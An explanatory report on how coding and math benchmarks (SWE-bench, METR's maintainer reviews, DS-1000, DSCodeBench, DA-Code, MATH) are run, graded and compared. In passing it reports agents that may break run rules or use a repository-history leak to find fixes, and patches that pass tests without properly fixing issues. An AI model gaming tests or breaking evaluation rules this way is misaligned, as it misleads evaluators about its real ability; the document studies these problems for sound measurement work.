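Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench tasks ten times each and found that extra memory raised scores by about 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues saw larger gaps between the best and worst runs of one unchanged agent. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless evaluators have documented and matched their resources.

A time limit can also make a slow but successful run count as a failure. Scale AI's team allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs, and 65 of those passed anyway. If the other 13 had also passed with more time, its score would have risen by only 2 points. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would have lowered it by 10 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task so that leading models rarely or never run out of time.

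The speed of the service that runs the model also matters when the time limit is tight. Anthropic's engineers noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but they have not measured the effect.

On some SWE-bench Pro tasks, the old grading software started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crashed before running any tests, so Scale AI's team capped the number at four. According to Epoch AI, the original SWE-bench recipes generally don't fix the exact versions of supporting libraries, so two evaluators who build the same container at different times may get different software.

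### What a comparable run should disclose

CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this by reading their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not give a clear preferred setting. To make such differences visible, a published score should come with at least this information:

- whether the agent could use the internet during the run, which sites it could reach, and whether the scaffold offered web search outside the sandbox;
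- whether the container included commits from after the issue, and which version of the containers the evaluator used;
- how much processing power and memory each task was guaranteed, and the limit at which the system killed the container;
- the limits on time and text, and whether unfinished work still went to the grader;
- whether grading took place in the agent's own sandbox or a fresh one, and which tasks the evaluator left out.

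For its own SWE-bench Verified runs, Epoch AI reports that it blocks network access and deletes all repository history after the issue, and it explains why it omits 16 tasks. It also publishes its text limits and keeps a dated log of changes. But it does not give memory or time limits, so another evaluator could follow its description and still run a somewhat different test.

Published transcripts let outsiders check whether the restrictions worked. After users discovered the history leak, they could search the public logs of earlier SWE-bench submissions for its effects. CAISI also recommends stating the rules in the agent's instructions and checking that agents follow them, because otherwise a score partly measures how willing a model is to break a rule. CAISI's own coding evaluations now run fully offline.

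Terminal-Bench uses version numbers to show when old scores stop being comparable. A change in the first number means evaluators must rerun their agents, for example because the tasks or resources have changed. If only the second number changes, they can regrade the saved work, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid. By that rule, sealing an environment requires a rerun, so open and sealed scores on SWE-bench Pro shouldn't be ranked together.

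## Maintainers review code that passed SWE-bench

An agent can pass a SWE-bench task without memorising or looking up the fix and still produce a patch that the project's maintainers would reject. Tests check what the code does, but maintainers also have to read it, extend it and keep it working for years. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that had passed the SWE-bench grader.

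### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for testing Python code. Their three projects supply 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR put each patch into a private copy of the project, restored to its state before the fix, and asked the maintainers to review it on GitHub as they would any other pull request. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. The maintainers either accepted it or requested changes. They gave the main reason for each rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%.

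The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the grader, and the main result is based on these. METR used the other 31, which had failed the grader, as a side check. For the main result, it assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader.

Reviewers disagree with one another and projects change their standards, so even good code sometimes gets rejected. To measure this, METR included 47 gold patches, which the projects had already merged, among the patches under review. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. But they rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so perhaps half of the rejected gold patches needed only finishing touches.

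### The gap with and without the human baseline

METR uses the 68% as a baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the human developers' patches. The adjustment doesn't change the grader's pass rates, because every gold patch passes the grader.

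On average, the maintainers' raw acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. Adjusting the acceptance rate by dividing it by 0.68 narrowed the gap to 24.2 points. These figures imply that the models passed the grader on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

By the same arithmetic, maintainers rejected about 61% of the patches that had passed the grader, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR says that roughly half would not be merged even after adjusting, which is between these two figures. The trade publication LeadDev reports half to two thirds, depending on the model, which is consistent with the unadjusted figure.

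METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline itself. With 47 gold patches, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline at the low end and about 30 with one at the high end, so its exact size is uncertain, but a gap remains across the whole interval.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 adjusted points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their gaps could reflect how strict the reviewer was or how strict the project is. METR found that the models' grader scores on these three projects closely matched their scores on all of Verified. But maintainers of other projects may be more or less demanding, and nobody reviewed patches for Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified's tasks.

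### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers sorted their main reasons for rejecting patches into three groups: poor code quality, such as bad style or disregard for the project's conventions; breaking other code; and failing to fix the issue.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, but its failures were less serious, because many tasks that had previously failed the grader now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

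A patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else is a false acceptance, and better tests could catch most such patches. Better tests would not catch code that works but is hard to maintain, which SWE-bench was not designed to measure. The gap METR found includes both problems, so it can't be read as the grader's error rate.

### One attempt, with no feedback

A gold patch is often the last of several drafts. OpenAI points out that pull requests in open-source projects often result from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The agents in METR's study submitted one draft and never saw a comment on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study measures how usable a benchmark submission is without revision, and a developer could get better code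 from the same model by giving it feedback over a few hours.

The review conditions were also artificial. Projects normally run tests and style checks automatically on each pull request, but these tools did not work on the old copies. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed an automated grader, but had no other automated results to go on. They may also have recognised some gold patches as code already in their project, which would raise the human baseline and make the agents look worse by comparison.

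Other choices helped the agents. METR deleted debugging files that they had left behind and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) suggests that ignoring missing tests mattered. In that study, METR's own staff reviewed an agent's work on 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent often wrote working code that no one could use as it was, partly because its test coverage was poor. Those tasks were also much larger, with human solutions that averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 for the gold patches in the later study.

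### Good patches that the grader failed

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which would exaggerate the gap if strict tests had failed many good patches. To check this, maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. They considered a failed patch valid on only one issue (3.7%).

The audits of Verified gave higher figures, from Epoch AI's 5% to 10% up to Aggarwal and Hu's 23%, but an audit can flag a task because its tests would reject a reasonable fix that no model has written. METR counted an issue only if a model had submitted such a fix and the maintainer also liked the code. Since the same maintainers turned down a third of the human patches, they probably turned down some correct model patches too. OpenAI and Epoch AI also looked where flaws were likely to be concentrated, while METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a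 follow-up check, and METR did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, one issue in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

A rate that high would weaken METR's result without overturning it. The models failed the grader on about 42% of tasks. If maintainers would have merged 3.7% of those patches, the raw acceptance rate would rise by less than 2 points. If they would have merged 19%, it would rise by 8 points, leaving a raw gap of about 27 points and an adjusted gap of about 12.

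### Whether approval is rising more slowly

METR also fitted trend lines to the five models' results by release date. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20, so chance could explain the difference. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate. METR calls this weak evidence, which seems right.

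The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, concluding from the same five acceptance rates that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It fits a line to the rates of all but one of the models, predicts the rate of the one left out, and repeats this for each model. A flat line had a lower mean squared error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129).

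Those errors correspond to typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points. With five models, that difference is too small to distinguish slow progress from none. A flat line also implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR saw a large improvement between them.

METR also presents the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

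| Model | Time horizon by the grader | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough because SWE-bench's time estimates come in wide bands. The shortest band is "under 15 minutes", and every figure in the last column falls inside it. METR trusts the overall finding that the grader makes horizons look much longer, but draws no conclusion about how fast the horizon based on maintainers' reviews is growing.

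Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that pace, a model would make up Claude Sonnet 4.5's roughly sevenfold gap in 8 to 17 months. This holds only if the maintainers' horizon doubles as fast as horizons measured by automatic graders, and METR's data aren't enough to tell whether it does.

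### Evidence from 2026 models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Later studies use other methods to measure whether these newer models' code could be merged, so the results below do not extend METR's series.

The most direct attempt is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write. For each task, a maintainer listed criteria for judging a patch and marked as blockers those it must meet to be merged. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other patch earns a weighted share of the points, some of which are for qualities such as readability.

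In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical today, but if the maintainers later change where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place. One of the blockers forbids this, and no test of the program's current output could detect it.

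Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks in June 2026 and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, gives 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and only 23.9% for Cognition's own SWE-2 model. The share of mergeable patches is probably higher than these scores, because a patch without blockers usually still loses some points. The prompts are deliberately brief. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't audit the criteria as they audited SWE-bench's tests.

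*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns maintainers' review comments into tests that run separately from the tests for the bug itself. Many repairs passed the ordinary tests but broke a constraint from a review.

Companies increasingly use a second model to review code, but the evidence so far suggests that one could not reliably replace METR's maintainers. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had passed Verified's tests. Stronger tests and a recheck had classed 55 of them as wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and the smaller models accepted at least 49%. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because the issues behind 32 of the 55 patches may not require what the stronger tests check.

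In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same real projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. For example, if 10% of the human pull requests had needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would have. Agents may have received different kinds of jobs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of their code. But all of this code had passed review, so maintainers' approval is an imperfect standard too.

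Maintainers' accounts from late 2026 are mixed. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, reports that AI-written fixes to a terminal program went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees many patches to the data-processing project DataFusion that work but solve the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Lamb attributes most of the new submissions to people who typed a short prompt and probably checked little of the result, so the quality of these patches may reflect the users as much as the models.

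Whether a maintainer merges a patch also depends on who takes responsibility for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a patch. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, and a contributor who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge.

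## DS-1000: short data science problems from Stack Overflow

A DS-1000 problem needs only a few lines of Python, such as code that merges the rows of a table or draws a chart with blue dashed grid lines, whereas a SWE-bench task gives an agent a whole project to repair. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) built *DS-1000* from questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post problems and vote on one another's answers. The researchers wanted problems that people working with data had run into. Most coding benchmarks with reliable tests at the time used competition or interview puzzles instead.

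### From question to test problem

Lai and colleagues selected 4,500 questions that each had an accepted answer, at least one vote and at least 1,000 views. Annotators scored each question on its clarity, practical usefulness and difficulty for a model, whether it included example inputs and outputs, and whether a program could check the answer. More than half were excluded because they asked for an explanation or other general content. In the end, 451 questions remained.

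The code in a Stack Overflow question rarely runs as posted, so the researchers wrote surrounding code for each question to import the libraries, create the example data and name the variable that must hold the answer. They took reference solutions from highly voted replies and corrected them where necessary. For example, one user wanted the column names that contain "spike" but are not exactly "spike", and the top reply ignored the second condition. Many questions about charts came with a picture, which models in 2022 could not read, so the researchers described the chart in words.

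They then wrote altered versions of many questions, which brought the total to 1,000 problems. The whole job took five people about 1,200 hours.

| Library | Used for | Source questions | Problems | Problems with rules about the code | Codex-002 score (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | Tables | 100 | 291 | 12% | 30.1% |
| NumPy | Arrays of numbers | 97 | 220 | 36% | 46.5% |
| Matplotlib | Charts | 111 | 155 | 0% | 57.0% |
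| Scikit-learn | Machine learning | 46 | 115 | 28% | 53.7% |
| SciPy | Scientific computing | 58 | 106 | 18% | 34.8% |
| PyTorch | Neural networks | 22 | 68 | 28% | 47.7% |
| TensorFlow | Neural networks | 17 | 45 | 20% | 53.4% |
| Total | | 451 | 1,000 | 19% | 43.3% |

Codex-002, an OpenAI model for writing code, scored highest of the five models that Lai and colleagues tested. Its scores varied a lot between libraries, so the overall score depends on the mix of libraries. For example, a study that keeps only NumPy, Pandas and Matplotlib uses 666 of the problems and leaves out all the machine learning problems.

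The problems are also less varied than if each came from a different source question, because each question supplies 2.2 of them on average. A model that misunderstands a question may fail every version of it, so the usual standard error is somewhat too small here, as it is for SWE-bench Verified.

### One problem from prompt to verdict

SciPy's sparse matrices save memory by storing only the entries that aren't zero. In one DS-1000 problem, a user wants to remove the diagonal of a sparse matrix and has tried b.setdiag(0), which sets the diagonal entries to zero but still stores them. A 2-by-2 matrix of ones therefore ends up with four stored numbers instead of two. Converting it to an ordinary matrix and back would fix this, but the user asks for another way.

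The prompt consists of this question and some code that creates the matrix b. The model has to supply the missing lines. The reference solution has two lines, b.setdiag(0) and b.eliminate_zeros().

A submission must pass both parts of the grader. The first part runs the submission on two test cases, here a 2-by-2 matrix of ones and an empty matrix. Each time it checks that b is still a sparse matrix, that its entries match those of the reference solution, and that it stores the same number of entries. The second part searches the submitted code for four expressions associated with converting a sparse matrix to an ordinary one, such as toarray().

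Repeating the user's own attempt gives the right entries but stores too many of them, so it fails the tests. Converting the result with toarray() and back passes the tests but fails the search for forbidden code. The two-line reference solution passes both. A list of forbidden expressions can't cover every conversion, though. Multiplying b by an ordinary identity matrix also produces an ordinary matrix, and it uses none of the four forbidden expressions.

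About a fifth of the problems have rules like this. Some ban loops where the library offers a faster operation, and others require a particular function. The tests also vary with the problem. When the answer is a set of random numbers, a statistical test checks whether they follow the right distribution. A chart passes if it is identical to the reference image or has the features the question asks for.

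### How often the grader is wrong

To measure the grader's errors, Lai and colleagues took ten problems from each library, generated 40 Codex-002 answers for each problem, and reviewed all 2,800 by hand. They found that 1.8% of the answers the grader accepted were wrong and 0.5% of those it rejected were right.

The study does not report the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, which is a different measure from the 1.8%. The 1.8% also depends on the model, because another model's mistakes could pass the tests more or less often. The sample is also more limited than the 2,800 answers suggest, because they cover only 70 problems. The grader accepted at least one wrong answer on four of these problems (5.7%) and rejected at least one right answer on four. With so few problems, the 95% interval around 5.7% runs from about 2% to 14%.

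DS-1000 does not seem to have had an audit on the scale of those for SWE-bench, only scattered complaints and corrections. Ecosyste.ms' *xlang-ai/ds-1000 issues and pull requests* lists user reports about unclear instructions, a confusing description of problem 327, and whether the grader needs to check a table's row labels. The file history on Hugging Face's *DS-1000* page includes a change labelled "fix 400, 401", presumably the numbers of two problems. The maintainers expect a small number of errors and acknowledge that they can't anticipate every reading of a question.

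### Separate processes and library versions

Evaluators can also introduce errors when they run the tests. The maintainers warn in their README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DS-1000 Data Science Code Generation*, that each problem should run in a separate Python process, because a small share of the TensorFlow and Matplotlib problems leave behind state that can affect the next problem. Matplotlib, for instance, keeps a current chart that later code in the same process can add to.

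A shared process can also make a wrong answer pass. Code that uses part of a library without importing it should fail with an error, but it works if an earlier submission in the same process has already imported that part.

Library updates are another possible source of error, because they add, rename and remove functions. Lai and colleagues used Python 3.7 and library versions from 2022. In April 2024 the maintainers released a simplified edition with Python 3.10 and newer libraries, and reported that scores were not very sensitive to the versions used. The published scores for Codex-002 fit this, at 39.2% in the original set-up and 38.8% in the new one with a similar prompt format. No library's score moved by more than about 3 points. But Codex-002 wrote its code in 2022. A current model may use functions that the test environment doesn't have, and this comparison doesn't measure how often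 that happens.

The prompt format affected scores more. Codex-002's best-known score, 43.3%, comes from a format in which it could see the code both before and after the gap. The simplified edition dropped that format, so the better baseline for scores on that edition is 38.8%, which Codex-002 achieved without seeing the code after the gap.

### Altered problems as a defence against memorisation

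Many models train on Stack Overflow, so they may have seen the original questions and answers. To check how much this could matter, Lai and colleagues first tested Codex-002 on numpy-100, a popular set of exercises that programmers have copied thousands of times on GitHub. The model scored 72.5% on a sample of 20 exercises. Its score fell to 50.8% when the researchers reworded the exercises, and to 23.6% when they changed the task itself, such as by asking for the position of the 99th element of an array instead of the 100th. In 36% of cases where the meaning had changed, the model still gave the answer to the original exercise, which is direct evidence of memorisation.

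The researchers therefore altered many of the Stack Overflow questions in one of three ways. The table compares Codex-002's scores on the altered problems with its scores on the originals, excluding Matplotlib.

| Alteration | Example | Problems in DS-1000 | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface change | Reword the question or replace its example data | 152 | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| Change of meaning | Ask for exponentials instead of inverses | 235 | 47.2% | 38.2% |
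| Harder rewrite | Ask for the lowest value instead of the highest, in a different layout | 162 | 46.8% | 21.0% |

These drops are much smaller than on numpy-100, except for the drop on harder rewrites, which the added difficulty could explain without any memorisation. The 9-point drop after a change of meaning suggests memorisation more strongly, but it is evidence only if the new versions are no harder for a model. The researchers judged them equally hard for people but did not measure their difficulty.

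The defence does not cover the other 451 problems, which are the original Stack Overflow questions with code added but no deliberate alteration. A model that has memorised the answer to one of these can still use it.

Altering the problems protected against memorisation only while the altered versions were new. The full set is now free to download, with reference solutions, from Hugging Face's *DS-1000 in simplified format* page. A model that cannot reuse the Stack Overflow answer to an altered problem could still recall the answer from this file. This does not prove that any particular model has memorised DS-1000, but it makes comparing scores on original and altered problems a poor test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised both would do well on both. Researchers would need to write new alterations, as they have done for mathematics problems.

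### Scores in late 2026

Researchers still use DS-1000. *DeepAnalyze* (2025), which presents a model for data analysis, includes it among 12 benchmarks. *AstaBench* (2025), a collection of tests for AI agents that assist scientists, uses it to cover routine data work in research. The agents can run code in a sandbox before they answer. Their leaderboard scores are based on 900 of the problems, and the other 100 are for development.

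Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, reproduces the leaderboard as it stood on 20 November 2026. These are some of its entries:

| Scaffold | Model | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPhD | Several | 87.3% | $0.054 |
| ReAct | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | $0.247 |
| ReAct | GPT-5.5 | 84.7% | $0.050 |
| ReAct | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | $0.044 |
| ReAct | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | $0.045 |
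| RoboPhD | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | $0.012 |
| ReAct | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.6% | $0.058 |
| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | $0.040 |
| RoboPhD | Mainly GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | $0.002 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 43.7% | $0.010 |
| Smolagents | GPT-4o | 16.8% | $0.137 |

ReAct and Smolagents are general-purpose scaffolds. The leaderboard's maintainers submitted the entries that use them, so those scores don't come from the companies that built the models. RoboPhD is Borthwick's own system, in which an AI model repeatedly writes and improves agent programs. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the program in first place, but that program calls other models to answer the problems, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 would do by itself.

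The four ReAct entries between 83.7% and 84.9% are too close to rank. By Wang's rule of thumb, ranking one entry above another at this level takes a lead of more than about 2.3 points on 900 problems, and more if versions of the same question tend to pass or fail together. Claude Opus 4.6's 5-point lead over the newer Opus 4.7 is harder to explain by chance. The cause is unclear, but agents don't see the grader's rules about forbidden or required code, so a model whose usual coding style breaks those rules could lose points despite getting the right results.

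The scaffold also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained almost 7 points by moving from ReAct to a RoboPhD program, at less than a third of the cost. But RoboPhD had an advantage because it develops its programs on the 100 reserved problems, while ReAct is not adapted to DS-1000. The top program rewrites loops into faster library operations, which the hidden rules sometimes require. If some of the 100 problems are versions of questions that also appear among the 900 test problems, RoboPhD may have developed its programs on near-copies of test problems.

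Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors. The top agent fails about 114 of the 900 problems. If the grader can reject right answers on 5.7% of problems, as in the 2022 sample, about 51 of the 900 would be affected. The grader won't reject every right answer to those problems, but such errors can lower the score of a model that already passes most problems by more than they could lower Codex-002's.

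### How little interaction the problems need

The cheapest RoboPhD program sends each problem to GPT-5.4 once, with a short instruction, and tidies the format of the reply. It scores 73.7%, which is 88% of GPT-5.4's score as a ReAct agent, at about one-twentieth of the cost. The ReAct agent's 10-point lead may come partly from running code and correcting mistakes, and partly from letting the model reason for longer.

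Models can do well with a single reply because the prompt contains almost everything they need. The data are usually a few rows written into the code, so there are no files to search or clean. The user has decided what to compute, and the average reference solution is 3.6 lines long. An agent can test its draft against the user's example but has little else to explore. A high score is good evidence that a model knows these libraries, but weak evidence that it could carry out an analysis from start to finish.

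### DSCodeBench: longer answers and more tests

Ouyang, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise DS-1000 for short, one-off solutions, too few tests and inconsistently structured descriptions, and built *DSCodeBench* to address these weaknesses. The 1,000 problems in *DSCodeBench* come from code on GitHub and cover ten libraries. Their solutions average 22.5 lines. Each problem has 200 test cases by default, compared with an average of 1.6 in DS-1000.

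They gave both benchmarks to the same ten models, without an agent scaffold:

| Model | DS-1000 | DSCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 41.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 22.8% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 17.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 13.6% | 15.5% |
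| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.5% | 7.4% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved about 5 DS-1000 problems and 74 of the supposedly harder ones. It is unlikely to know the libraries that poorly. Ouyang and colleagues report that models often gave empty or badly formatted answers on DS-1000, which they attribute to the way its prompts combine text and code. Such answers would also explain why the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did worse than the 6.7-billion one. But the researchers' own prompts or method of extracting answers may have contributed, so the low scores may not be due to the benchmark alone.

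The complaint about tests is stronger. GPT-4o's code passed some but not all of the tests on 9.5% of DSCodeBench problems. With only one or two tests per problem, some of that faulty code would have passed. The criticism of the descriptions is more a matter of taste. The descriptions in DS-1000 are wordy and informal because people wrote them while asking for help, and an assistant has to cope with such requests in practice.

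DSCodeBench's difficulty depends heavily on its problem descriptions. In the version published in 2026, Ouyang, Huang and colleagues report a score of 39.2% for GPT-4o, nearly double the earlier figure. The average description had grown from 276 words to 474 and now set out the logic of the solution. The researchers made other changes too, but GPT-4o had probably been losing points over details that the earlier descriptions left out.

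### DA-Code: files, several steps and partial credit

DSCodeBench problems are longer, but a model still answers them by writing one function. *DA-Code*, by Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), is closer to a data analyst's job. Each of its 500 tasks puts an agent in a sandbox with 5.7 files on average, some of them irrelevant. In one task, the agent finds several databases, along with documents that describe how they are organised and what standards the data must meet. The agent has to work out which files matter and can run shell commands, Python and SQL (a language for querying databases). The reference solutions average 85 lines.

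When the result is a table or a chart, the grader gives 1 or 0. A table must match the reference exactly in the columns the task specifies, so one wrong value loses all the credit. For a chart, the grader compares the plotted data and the requested settings. Machine learning tasks, which make up a fifth of the benchmark, can earn anything in between:

score = min(1, max(0, (s − s_baseline) / (s_best − s_baseline)))

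Here, s is the agent's result on a measure such as accuracy, s_baseline is the level that earns no credit, and s_best is the level that earns full credit. If s_baseline is 70% and s_best is 90%, an agent with 85% accuracy scores 0.75. Because agents can earn partial credit, they can raise their DA-Code average without fully completing more tasks, so the average is not a pass rate.

The best model scored 30.5% on DA-Code in 2024, which tells us little about current models. Some of the tasks may also be unreliable. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing how well AI models judge agents' work, uses only DA-Code's data manipulation and data insights tasks, which were judged the most reliable and consistent after a manual inspection of the benchmark. The other categories contain 348 of the 500 tasks.

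## MATH: competition problems and the MATH-500 subset

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Every problem comes with a worked solution that ends in one final answer, usually a number or a formula. The grader compares a model's answer with this reference answer, whereas a DS-1000 answer is code that the grader can run.

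The problems cover prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, on a scale taken from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company. AIME problems are Level 5. The scale is relative to the subject, so a Level 5 prealgebra problem may be easier than a Level 3 precalculus problem. Diagrams are written as drawing code, so models that can't read images can attempt the geometry problems.

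To get a rough human baseline, the researchers gave 20 random test problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips.

The dataset's ownership is in dispute. Art of Problem Solving (2025) alleged in a takedown notice that all of MATH appeared to come from Alcumus, its online practice system. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now shows only a description, and access to the data is disabled. Other copies are still in use.

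### One problem and its grading

One problem states that the equation x² + 2x = i has two complex solutions and asks for the product of their real parts. Adding 1 to both sides gives (x + 1)² = 1 + i. The number 1 + i has length √2 and lies at an angle of π/4, so its square roots have length ⁴√2 and lie at π/8 and in the opposite direction. The real parts of the two solutions are therefore −1 + ⁴√2 cos(π/8) and −1 − ⁴√2 cos(π/8), and their product is

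1 − √2 cos²(π/8) = 1 − (√2 + 1)/2 = (1 − √2)/2

MATH's solutions mark the final answer with \boxed, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The grader extracts the contents of the same command from the model's reply and compares them with the reference answer, without checking the reasoning.

The original grader compares text, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to limit the ways of writing an answer. Reference answers follow fixed conventions, such as listing a polynomial's terms from the highest power down. The grader ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The researchers expected these rules to cover nearly all equivalent answers.

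But a model could also answer 1/2 − √2/2, and none of the listed rules converts that to (1 − √2)/2. This mattered less in 2021, because most of the models tested had trained on MATH's solutions and learned its conventions. Later models answer in styles learned from other data.

### Identical answers, scored at 19% and 96%

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of checker can affect scores by applying three checkers to the same answers from two open models, each of which attempted 500 MATH problems eight times.

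| Checker | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a line starting "Answer:", compares text | 18.55% | 35.05% |
| Also finds boxed answers, compares text | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| Finds boxed answers, compares them with algebra software | 96.35% | 94.53% |

The models were prompted to finish with an "Answer:" line, but they had been trained to box the answer and often did only that. The algebra software then marked equivalent answers as correct, such as 2√2 where the reference has √8. The choice of checker changes which model scores higher. The larger model leads by 16.5 points with the first checker and trails by almost 2 with the last.

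A checker can also make training look far more effective than it was. Training Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly raised its score from 18.55% to 84.97% with the first checker but lowered it from 96.35% to 93.00% with the last. The training had mainly changed how the model wrote its answers. It used the "Answer:" line more often, and the last checker missed some answers in that format. When both formats were recognised, the trained model scored about 96%, close to its score before training.

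Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, had similar trouble with its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard used the 1,324 Level 5 problems in MATH's test split and expected each answer inside a fixed sentence. In July 2024, the forum user invalid-access (2024) asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72%. The maintainers then corrected how their software extracted answers. The model's score was 31% by the time of a later thread, MaziyarPanahi's *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*. A maintainer explained there that they had reused the model's old replies.

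That repair did not go far enough. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes replacing the checker and rescoring all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. On average, models were credited with solving 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because the old checker often could not read boxed answers. It also failed on answers such as "100%" and could not compare matrices or sets. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, probably because many algebra problems have several solutions, so the answer is a set.

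A more flexible checker can accept answers it should reject. Math-Verify accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, although a problem may ask for an exact value. If a problem asks for the factorised form of x² − 2x + 1, a checker that tests only whether two expressions are equal would accept x² − 2x + 1 itself.

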